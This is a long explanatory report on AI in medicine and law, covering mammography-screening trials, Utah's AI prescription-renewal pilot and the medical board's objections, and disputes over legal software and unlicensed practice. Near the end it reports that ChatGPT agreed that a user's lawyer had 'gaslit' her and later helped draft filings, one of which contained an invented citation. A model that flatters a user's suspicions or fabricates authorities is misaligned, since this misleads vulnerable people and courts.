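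The gain at screening is harder to interpret. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the women had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Finding the extra cancers therefore prevented an interval cancer in about one case in seven. The rest were either cancers that a later screening round would have found, so the women were diagnosed earlier, or cancers that would never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but a slow-growing cancer can look the same. Only further rounds of screening can settle the question, since the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the first explanation is right.

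### Which objections the trial answers

MASAI is evidence against the claim that nobody can safely take a radiologist out of the process, at least for the second of two readers, but it is much weaker evidence for countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Most women in the AI group had one radiologist and software that marked suspicious areas, which is how American clinics used CAD. The comparison group had two radiologists, so the trial did not measure what AI adds to one. Swedish radiologists also recalled about 2% of women, while the American clinics in Fenton's study recalled 10% to 13%, and the software may have a different effect on radiologists who recall more women. In a single-reading country, removing a reader also means that no radiologist sees the mammogram. American approvals have moved in other directions. For example, the FDA cleared software in November 2026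 that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammography News*.

The trial also provides little evidence about rare cancers. It had roughly 360 cancers in the group with two radiologists and 420 in the AI group, counting both screening and interval cancers. A type that makes up 1% of breast cancers would have appeared about four times in each group. The software could have missed all of them without changing the overall result.

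The societies' point about different scanners also holds, because the trial tested one version of one product in one Swedish programme. Updating the software can also change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study from 2026, compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads. This update was an improvement, but the next might not be, and no programme can run a five-year trial for each one.

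### Software that clears mammograms alone

PRAIM, a larger but less reliable study from Germany, covered about 460,000 women at 12 screening sites, where radiologists chose whether to use AI from the Berlin company Vara. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using it (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3), according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). Because the study did not assign cases at random, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

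In October 2025 Vara received European certification for its software as an independent second reader. On 2 September 2026 it announced another certificate, the first for breast-screening AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist. Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal, so the savings could be large.

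The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the main published evidence behind the certificate, tested AI-supported double reading rather than AI working alone. MASAI did not test AI alone either, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram. The closest evidence is a Norwegian study, described by Yao and Chae, in which AI triage of 30,724 3D mammograms could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This was a calculation on old images, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the suspicious cases.

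Vara addresses the objection about scanners with a monitoring system that tracks equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the figures fall outside set limits. This is close to what the American societies asked for in 2020. The system should quickly show changes in equipment or in the software's scores, but missed cancers will take longer to detect. A site that screens 1,000 women a month finds about six cancers. If a new scanner made the software miss a fifth of them, the shortfall would take roughly a year and a half to stand out from chance.

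National guidelines determine whether programmes may use the software this way, and some forbid it. The European Union has postponed its requirement for human oversight of AI in medical devices until August 2028. Programmes have gone further in adopting the more cautious method, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported reading.

### What the wait cost

MASAI's final result came nearly five years after the first woman enrolled. Going by that result, for every 100,000 women a programme screened with two radiologists in the meantime, it missed about 140 cancers that AI-supported reading would have found. About 20 of those would have been diagnosed between screenings, as interval cancers, though the true number could be zero. For the same 100,000 women, radiologists also did about 88,000 readings that the AI method would have made unnecessary, in programmes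 that were short of readers.

Part of the delay was unavoidable, because interval cancers take two years to appear. Programmes could have reduced the rest by adopting the method after the interim results, which already showed no loss of detection and no rise in false positives, and then monitoring their own interval cancers. These estimates also assume that a programme would have chosen a product as good as the one in the trial. In 2021 programmes had no reliable way to identify such a product, and American clinics had already had poor results from buying CAD before testing it.

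The 2020 letter probably explains little of the European delay. It was addressed to an American regulator, and a radiologist ran the trial that supplied the evidence. The letter is more likely to have had influence in the United States, where it argued for keeping a radiologist on every mammogram. Whether that leaves American women worse off is unknown, because MASAI did not test reading mammograms without one.

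## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the state medical board

In 2020 American radiologists' societies asked the FDA to hold off on software that works without a doctor. Utah is instead letting a company, Doctronic, try such software for prescription renewals, under supervision that loosens in stages. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. In April most members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, but within weeks it proposed changes to several parts that doctors and pharmacists had criticised.

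### The sandbox and the agreement

Utah allowed AI prescription renewals through a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company run a product for a limited time under waived rules and closer monitoring. The state already had a sandbox for legal services, and in 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) to run another for AI products in any industry. Zach Boyd, the office's director, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the sandbox accepts products with no good route to approval under current law, including some that current law forbids.

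The AI office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025, and the state has published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal, or against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Patients who are harmed can still sue. Federal law is also an obstacle, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

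Doctronic runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. To support its application, it cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the software's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug someone has taken for years. The results still impressed the state's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

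### How a renewal proceeds

The software may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Most are common long-term medicines, such as statins, blood pressure tablets, inhalers, antidepressants and birth control. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The fee is $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

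A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national electronic prescribing network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
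4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then recommends a renewal or escalates the case, which means handing it to a doctor.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

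The agreement sets out three phases:

- In phase one, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the renewal goes out first and the review comes afterwards. The signed agreement has doctors checking every renewal for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare later reported that the company would check a 10% sample.
- In phase three, doctors check random samples, which the agreement sets at 5–10% of renewals each month.

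Accounts differ on whether phase two checks every renewal or a 10% sample. If 1% of 1,000 renewals were wrong, checking them all would find about ten errors, while checking a 10% sample would find about one. Accounts of phase one also differ. The agreement ends it after 250 patients, while Medical Economics describes 250 decisions for each class of drug, which would take far longer.

### The board's letter and the state's reply

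The medical licensing board advises the state on licensing and disciplining doctors. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it "was made aware of this agreement only after its implementation" and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the 14 members signed, eight of them doctors and three physician assistants. The two members representing the public did not sign.

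Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that "we will not be suspending the pilot at this time", because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They also said the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting, and reminded members that their role was advisory.

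The board's complaint about timing was fair. The officials did not dispute it, but replied that several other medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that Boyd had explained it to the board in March, two months after launch. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic had promised to share its performance results with the medical board, so the board's interest was predictable.

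Some of the letter's objections are specific and can be tested. The board wrote that each refill requires a clinician to adjust doses and check for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the drug no longer works. Without this, it wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The officials replied that the software asks about nearly all of these and escalates difficult cases. An outsider could check that reply against the transcripts.

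Questioning patients has limits, however, because they cannot feel a slow decline in their kidney function and some leave things out. At the board's next meeting, its chair, Alan Smith, a doctor and pharmacist, argued that the software can be only as good as what patients tell it, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the patient's regular doctor does not hear about the renewal, so nobody who knows the patient's history can spot an omission.

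In other parts of the letter, the board claims jurisdiction. It wrote that overseeing refills is "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" and that people with medical backgrounds must review every proposal before it starts. Data from the pilot could not settle whether only licensed people may do the work. The demand for earlier review is easier to defend. The state had consulted Utah clinicians before launch, and they removed several risky drugs from the pilot's list but left in flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticised the list in public, and the AI office then proposed to remove flecainide. The boards might have caught the problem months earlier if the state had asked them.

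The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The officials denied any interest in the outcome beyond good policy. Doctors also had some money at stake, though probably not much in the renewals. Doctronic's proposal cites an article from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, on how doctors can save two hours a day by writing year-long prescriptions. Doctors are paid for the visit they require before a renewal, rather than for the renewal itself, and a $4 renewal could replace some of those visits. Doctronic had much more to gain, since it hopes to add drugs to the list and has talked to regulators in Arizona.

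### The doctors' associations and the state's case

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack "appropriate physician oversight", and that medicine also takes judgement, context and accountability. His position depends on what "appropriate" means. If a doctor must review every renewal before it is issued, no result from the pilot could change the AMA's position, just as no trial could satisfy the radiologists' guideline on qualified users. If reviewing a well-designed sample could be enough, the AMA and the state disagree much less than they appear to. The Cicero Institute's model bill takes the opposite view, since it would license AI systems themselves.

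In May the consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the AI office to support the board's letter calling for the pilot to be suspended. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

Utah defends AI prescription renewals as a way to help patients who run out of medicine. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) cites estimates that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and by one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office expects the software to cut the wait for a renewal to minutes and to help rural patients and people between doctors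 the most.

The pilot could prevent only a small part of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription filled, which would be some 37,500 deaths a year nationally. Utah, with about 1% of the country's population, would account for roughly 375 of them. That 30% also includes people who cannot afford their medicine, whom a quick renewal does not help. Saving even a few dozen lives a year would be a good return on cheap software, but about three months into the pilot the AI office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

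The memo's comparison with ordinary practice is a better argument. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue after a brief look, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber. If the state required full medical records from Doctronic, it would hold the software to a stricter standard. But the office also explained that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist often knows the patient, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

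### The first five months

In May the state published figures for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages, and for every 1,000 requests they work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 renewal requests | Number (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor approved | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
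| – neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Software escalated the case | 280 |
| – doctor agreed that more information was needed | 193 |
| – doctor judged the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor approved were not necessarily dangerous. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, doctors who held back a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software cannot get that information by asking questions, so the disagreements, though few, fit the critics' main worry.

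The state's headline figure is that at least one of two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals the first approved and questioned 5% of them, about 33 more would have been in dispute. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, claims that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, but the lack of second reviews for approved cases weakens that claim too. To measure how often doctors agree, the state would need two of them to review the same ordinary cases, not only the disputed ones.

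The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, so they had a reason to want the product to succeed. They judged each case after the software had made a recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely. The AI office reports no serious safety incidents, but a doctor approved every renewal before any patient received it, so that record cannot show how the software would perform alone.

The sample was small as well. If the doctors had seen no serious harm in 300 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, by the rule of three that applied to the Sedasys trial. An error that harms one patient in several thousand would almost certainly not show up in phase one, and probably not in the next 1,000 patients either.

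The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, reports how serious the disagreements between Doctronic's doctors and its software were. Doctronic, again assessing its own system, rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

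The 87 overly cautious escalations are the pilot's false alarms. The next step for each of these patients was an extra telehealth appointment with a doctor. Human Progress reposted a summary that describes overcaution as welcome in a new system, with the hope of reducing it later. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. As with sepsis alerts, a looser threshold would spare some of the 87 an appointment, but would probably also approve renewals for some of the 193 patients whom doctors agreed should not get one yet.

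### What the objections changed

The pilot continued, so the letter's main demand was not met. The complaints about particular drugs had more effect. In its memo of 6 May, the AI office credits "public commentary by members of the Utah Boards of Pharmacy and Medicine" for its proposals on flecainide, blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Such direct evidence that an objection changed a system is unusual.

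For three drugs that reduce clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), the office proposed that the software ask patients before every refill about signs of bleeding, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned surgery. Any "yes" answer would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the software would need a recent blood test on file around the first refill.

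These proposals are hard to reconcile with another part of the memo, where the office argued that Doctronic need not obtain full medical records because the list already left out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the office also wrote that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, and both were on the list, as was chlorthalidone. The office considered requiring records or a free video visit before any renewal, encouraging them and noting why patients decline, or changing nothing. It recommended encouragement because a strict rule would exclude some of the people the pilot was meant to help.

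The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic had meanwhile advertised a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals.

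Proposals are not changes, and the state's later slides for the board describe the changes more vaguely than the memo does.

| Subject | Proposed on 6 May | What the state later reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart drugs | Remove from the list | "One drug removed", without its name |
| Blood thinners, steroids, chlorthalidone | Screening questions, doctor's visits, blood tests | Process clarified for "certain drugs" |
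| Medical records | Encourage patients to share them or have a free video visit | Improved requirements |
| Liability | Strike the disclaimers, lift the damages cap | Terms updated to clarify liability |
| Checks on the company's data | – | Outside evaluation started |
| Role of the medical board | – | Joint working group set up; board asked to help assess about 40 new proposals |

The removed drug is almost certainly flecainide, because the memo named no other single drug for removal. It is less clear whether the software now asks every screening question about blood thinners, because the slides list the items as "pilot enhancements" without detailing what Doctronic had put in place. The outside evaluation is probably the most useful of these items, because it could make up for the weakness of having Doctronic's own doctors review its work.

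The working group came after the board had corrected its procedure. On 21 May members voted unanimously, in a public meeting, to ratify the letter and to ask for a joint meeting with the AI office. Both public members attended the vote and then explained why they had not signed the letter in April, but the minutes omit their reasons.

The resistance placed very little burden on patients, because the state never stopped the pilot and people could still get renewals. The extra questions and visits for blood thinners will take some patients more time, but that seems reasonable for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

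### Expansion and the draft law

By October the state had approved Legion Health as well as Doctronic. Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the software to hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, and a doctor has to review the first 250 requests.

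On 5 October the state announced three more pilots, for acne prescriptions, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, is the first in which AI may write an initial prescription. It starts at $4.99 a month, and doctors review it in three stages, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also signed contracts with the AI office to test tools and report back; KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) lists them among the partners.

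The state seems to have learned from the dispute. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the October pilots came with outside evaluators. The state had added outside validation to Doctronic's pilot only after the launch. A network of clinicians and researchers now reviews new proposals for clinical appropriateness and suggests safeguards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*.

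The pace also bears out a warning from Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford. She considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk, but predicted that approving one use of AI would quickly lead to far wider use than anyone had planned. She calls this "scope creep," a term doctors usually apply to other clinicians. When the state announced the Doctronic pilot in January, it stressed that the AI would not issue new prescriptions. Nine months later it approved another company's AI to issue them. Most prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey opposed this if no clinician reviewed each decision.

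Doctronic has moved more slowly. Its pilot was still in phase one seven months after the launch, and by early December there was no sign that it had moved to phase two. The original 12 months ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the pilot as running under its agreement on 1 December, so the state has probably granted the extension.

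On 24 November the AI office published a draft law on clinical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. It defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, does not count. Phases two and three of Doctronic's pilot would not meet this definition. In April state officials had described the sampling in phase three as "continued clinical oversight".

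The draft would allow such systems only inside the sandbox, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability. If a system acts before a clinician's review, patients could sue whoever controls it, including its developer, as they would a doctor. The board would therefore get most of what it wanted on accountability and the meaning of oversight, but not the rule that only a licensed practitioner may renew a prescription.

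## Legal software for the public and the rules against unlicensed practice

Utah set up a sandbox for legal services before it let AI renew prescriptions. Legal services needed one because most American states prohibit anyone without a law licence from providing them, an offence known as the unauthorised practice of law. Since the 1990s, bar authorities, which license lawyers and police the profession, have used this prohibition against a program that wrote wills, a website that filled in forms and a chatbot meant to coach a driver in traffic court. The authorities rarely had figures on how often the software was wrong.

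### What the rules forbid, and why

Rules against unlicensed practice vary by state, but they centre on advice about one person's legal problem. In New York, practising law includes giving advice "directed to particular clients", according to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). Anyone may publish a guide to debt or divorce, and people may represent themselves in court. But an unlicensed friend who tells a defendant which boxes to tick on a court form breaks the law, even if the help is free.

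New York's attorney general can sue offenders, and a court can hold them in contempt. In other states, the bar or a committee appointed by the state's supreme court enforces the rules, often starting with a letter telling the offender to stop. Lawyers hold most of the seats on these bodies, as practitioners do on most licensing boards.

The official reason for the rules against unlicensed practice is to protect clients. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and described the licence as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders" (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Modern judges add that lawyers must pass exams and a character check, which should keep out the incompetent and the dishonest.

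The history also supports the turf theory. Several states once let almost anyone practise law, and in 1842 New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21. In the late 1800s companies began to do legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* describes a brief arguing that established lawyers pushed for such restrictions to limit competition. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that unlicensed advice is safe.

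### Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom

Quicken Family Lawyer was a cheap program for home computers that asked the user questions and produced a will, a lease or one of about 100 other documents. A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court sued its maker, Parsons Technology, and in January 1999 a federal judge banned its sale in Texas. The judge reasoned that the program did more than a book of forms because it added and removed clauses according to the user's answers, a test that did not depend on the quality of the wills.

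The Texas legislature reversed the result within months by exempting software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and the appeals court then lifted the ban. The new law did not require anyone to report errors, so it produced no data on the quality of the documents. The warning is also a weak safeguard, because someone who cannot afford a lawyer has no better option after reading it.

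LegalZoom, a website that turns customers' answers into legal documents, had a longer dispute in North Carolina. The State Bar told it to stop in 2008, and LegalZoom sued in 2011. In 2015 it added a federal antitrust suit, a few months after the US Supreme Court ruled against the same state's dental board. The two sides settled that October, and LegalZoom agreed to have a North Carolina lawyer review its blank templates and to tell customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer's advice. North Carolina passed a similar law in 2016.

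The review of templates improved on the Texas warning because it can catch specific defects, such as a will that does not meet the state's witness requirements. The bar could have asked for it in 2008. LegalZoom also accused the bar of refusing to register its prepaid plans. Protecting the public from unlicensed advice is a poor explanation for that refusal, since the plans would have connected customers with licensed lawyers.

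### Upsolve's free-speech suit

The nonprofit Upsolve wants to train people who are not lawyers to help New Yorkers sued over debts. Defendants tick their defences on a one-page state form, but some of the boxes use terms such as "laches" (an unreasonable delay in suing). The volunteers would ask a set list of questions and give free advice on which boxes to tick. In Upsolve's court case, all parties agreed that this would break New York's rules, but Upsolve argued that the First Amendment protects the advice. The case matters for software because a program that turns a user's answers into advice does the same job as the volunteers.

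A federal judge sided with Upsolve in 2022 and barred the state from enforcing the rules against it. On 9 September 2025 the Second Circuit lifted that order. It agreed that the rules restrict speech, but held that they do so regardless of the message. The rules therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether they serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

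In March 2026 the trial court, now under Judge Lewis Kaplan, ruled for the state. *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of the opinion. Kaplan held that it did not matter whether Upsolve's advice would be reliable, because the test concerns the rule's general effect. He wrote that "no amount of extrinsic evidence" could show that the requirements for a licence were unreasonably burdensome. He also noted that Upsolve could lawfully put its whole training guide online, although giving the same advice in conversation is illegal. He justified this distinction by arguing that people are most likely to rely on advice about their own case.

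Upsolve has appealed again. Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief* for the Manhattan Institute, which supports Upsolve, says the main question now is whether the state needs evidence that the advice harms anyone.

Some of the opposition to Upsolve came from legal-aid groups, which do not charge their clients and so had no fees to lose. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction* reports that they backed the state, along with consumer-law experts and civil rights groups, while the NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice backed Upsolve. The legal-aid groups may have worried that less careful advisers could use a ruling in Upsolve's favour.

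According to the Second Circuit, between 70% and 90% of people sued over debts in New York never respond, so they lose without a judge looking at the claim, even though some do not owe the money. Legal advice would have to be very bad to leave most of them worse off, although it could hurt a defendant who would otherwise have found a lawyer.

### DoNotPay

Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, and later sold it by subscription as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 he announced that the software would advise a defendant during a traffic hearing the following month. It would listen through the defendant's phone and dictate replies into an earpiece, and the company would pay any fine. Browder called off the plan before the hearing, saying that several state bars had threatened him and that one official had mentioned six months in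 jail.

Browder is the main source for these threats, which concerned practising law without a licence. There were other good reasons to stop the experiment, since many courts ban such devices and a defendant would have had only seconds to judge each line the software suggested. But the defendant risked little, and because the hearing never took place, nobody learned how well the software would have done.

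The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, examined DoNotPay's evidence for its claims rather than its licence. The FTC (2025) summarises its September 2024 complaint as alleging that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had not hired lawyers to check its work. Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over World's First Robot Lawyer* reports that, according to the complaint, a press quotation comparing the service to human lawyers came from a Los Angeles Times site where high school students post their own articles.

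DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The service cost $36 every two months, so $193,000 equals about one year of fees from 900 subscribers.

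The FTC objected that DoNotPay had not tested its product, which does not prove that the documents it produced were bad. The company could have answered this objection with test results, but it had none. The order also allows DoNotPay to compare itself with lawyers if it later passes such a test, whereas a bar that objects to the missing licence would object even to a perfect program.

The licence rule did work faster. The bars stopped the courtroom plan before it could hurt anyone, whereas the FTC issued its order years after the first of those subscribers had paid. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, also sued DoNotPay for false advertising, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that the company had harmed it.

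### What exclusion costs

Poor Americans got no help or not enough with 86% of their civil legal problems, such as eviction and debt, in 2017 and with 92% in 2022, the year of the latest survey. Frontline Justice's *Public Comment on Proposed California Rules of Court* cites these figures from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid across the United States.

That is an upper limit on what looser rules could fix. Some of these problems need a lawyer in the courtroom, and some people would not use a program or a volunteer even if one were available. Still, for most poor people the realistic alternative to unlicensed help is no help, so a competent lawyer's work is the wrong standard for judging it.

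Many people now get unlicensed help anyway. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. The figure is rough because AI detection software makes mistakes. But the rules increasingly keep out specialised services that would need permission to operate, even though general chatbots already answer the same questions without it.

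### Complaints in Utah and Arizona

In 2020 Arizona began letting people who are not lawyers own law firms. Utah's sandbox, created the same year, went further because it could also waive the ban on unlicensed practice for approved companies. The table draws on Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), IAALS's *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S.*, and Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel's *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (2025). IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, designed the model for Utah's sandbox, so it is not a neutral source.

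| | Utah | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Who may give legal advice | Approved companies may use nonlawyers or software | No change for these firms |
| Approved companies, 2022 | 39 | 19 |
| Approved companies, April 2025 | 11 | 136 |
| Complaints | 14 in 76,216 services by January 2024, nine of them about harm | 24 charges, two of which led to formal complaints against firms |

Utah's sandbox had one complaint of any kind for every 5,444 services, and one complaint about harm for every 8,468. No one collects the same figures for ordinary lawyers, but Arizona's discipline data allow a crude comparison. In 2023 the state had 25,820 active lawyers and 2,797 charges against them, or about 11 per 100 lawyers. Arizona's lawyers would match Utah's overall complaint rate only if each provided about 590 services a year, more than two every working day. Few lawyers do that much, although many of Utah's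 services were probably small jobs. So there is no sign that the sandbox was worse than ordinary practice, but the comparison is too loose to show that it was better.

Utah's total also overstates how much was tested, because lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about four-fifths of the services. Nonlawyers and other software provided about 13,900, also with some lawyer involvement. If all nine complaints about harm had concerned this smaller group, the rate would be about one per 1,550 services. The only company approved to work without any lawyer withdrew before serving anyone. An interim report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) confirms that no lawyer-free AI service ever ran in the sandbox, and adds that AI became good enough for complex legal tasks only in 2025. Utah therefore has almost no evidence about the kind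 of software that people now use.

The legal profession was partly responsible for the sandbox's decline. Cornett and colleagues report that resistance from parts of the profession helped shape the sandbox's rules, and regulators later narrowed who could take part. The committee behind the interim report thinks the changing rules drove away investors. It also found that no company with nonlawyer owners had measurably improved access to justice, which was the reason for admitting them.

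LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) summarises a newspaper investigation in which more than a dozen firms licensed in Arizona faced accusations of harming clients or breaking consumer law, for example through illegal robocalls. Only two had been disciplined, both mildly. Several members of the committee that advises on licences also earned money from firms applying for them, a conflict of interest similar to those Allensworth found on licensing boards.

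Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers who had found "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm", replied that she had not yet seen data showing more harm at these firms than at ordinary ones. She is right that the newspaper had no comparison group. The accusations also concern investors' sales methods at firms that employ lawyers, so they have little bearing on whether software gives good advice.

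### Harm that appears late

The bar's best argument is that complaints are a poor measure of bad legal advice. A client who loses a case because nobody raised the right defence may never learn that there was one. A faulty will can go unnoticed until the client dies, which may be decades later. The argument applies directly to Utah, where end-of-life planning was the largest category of service in 15 of the first 18 months with data. Hardly any of the wills made through those services can have taken effect by January 2024.

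If only one in 100 harmed clients complained, Utah's nine complaints would represent about 900 injuries, or one in every 85 services. The Arizona investigation also suggests underreporting, because reporters who interviewed clients and read court files found problems that the official discipline figures did not reflect.

A lawyer can check legal work without waiting for a complaint, for example by reading a will to see whether it meets the state's requirements. Utah audited services in this way three times and found no substantial harm, but three audits are far too few to rule it out. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen wills would show much more. Software makes such checks easier because a faulty template repeats the same mistake for every customer, and whoever finds the mistake can trace every customer affected.

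Mistakes in wills drafted by licensed lawyers can also surface late, and no one checks a sample of those wills either. A client who discovers a lawyer's mistake can complain to the bar and sue for malpractice, which is an advantage of licensing, but it helps only people who had a lawyer and noticed the mistake. If bar authorities believe that wills prepared without a lawyer are worse, they could commission a blind comparison for far less than the North Carolina litigation cost.

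### Suits against chatbot makers

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over ChatGPT's help to Graciela Dela Torre. By Nippon's account, she settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later asked her lawyer to reopen it. The lawyer told her that her signed release ruled this out. She gave the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed, and she fired her lawyers. It then helped her write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, and one of the filings contained an invented citation.

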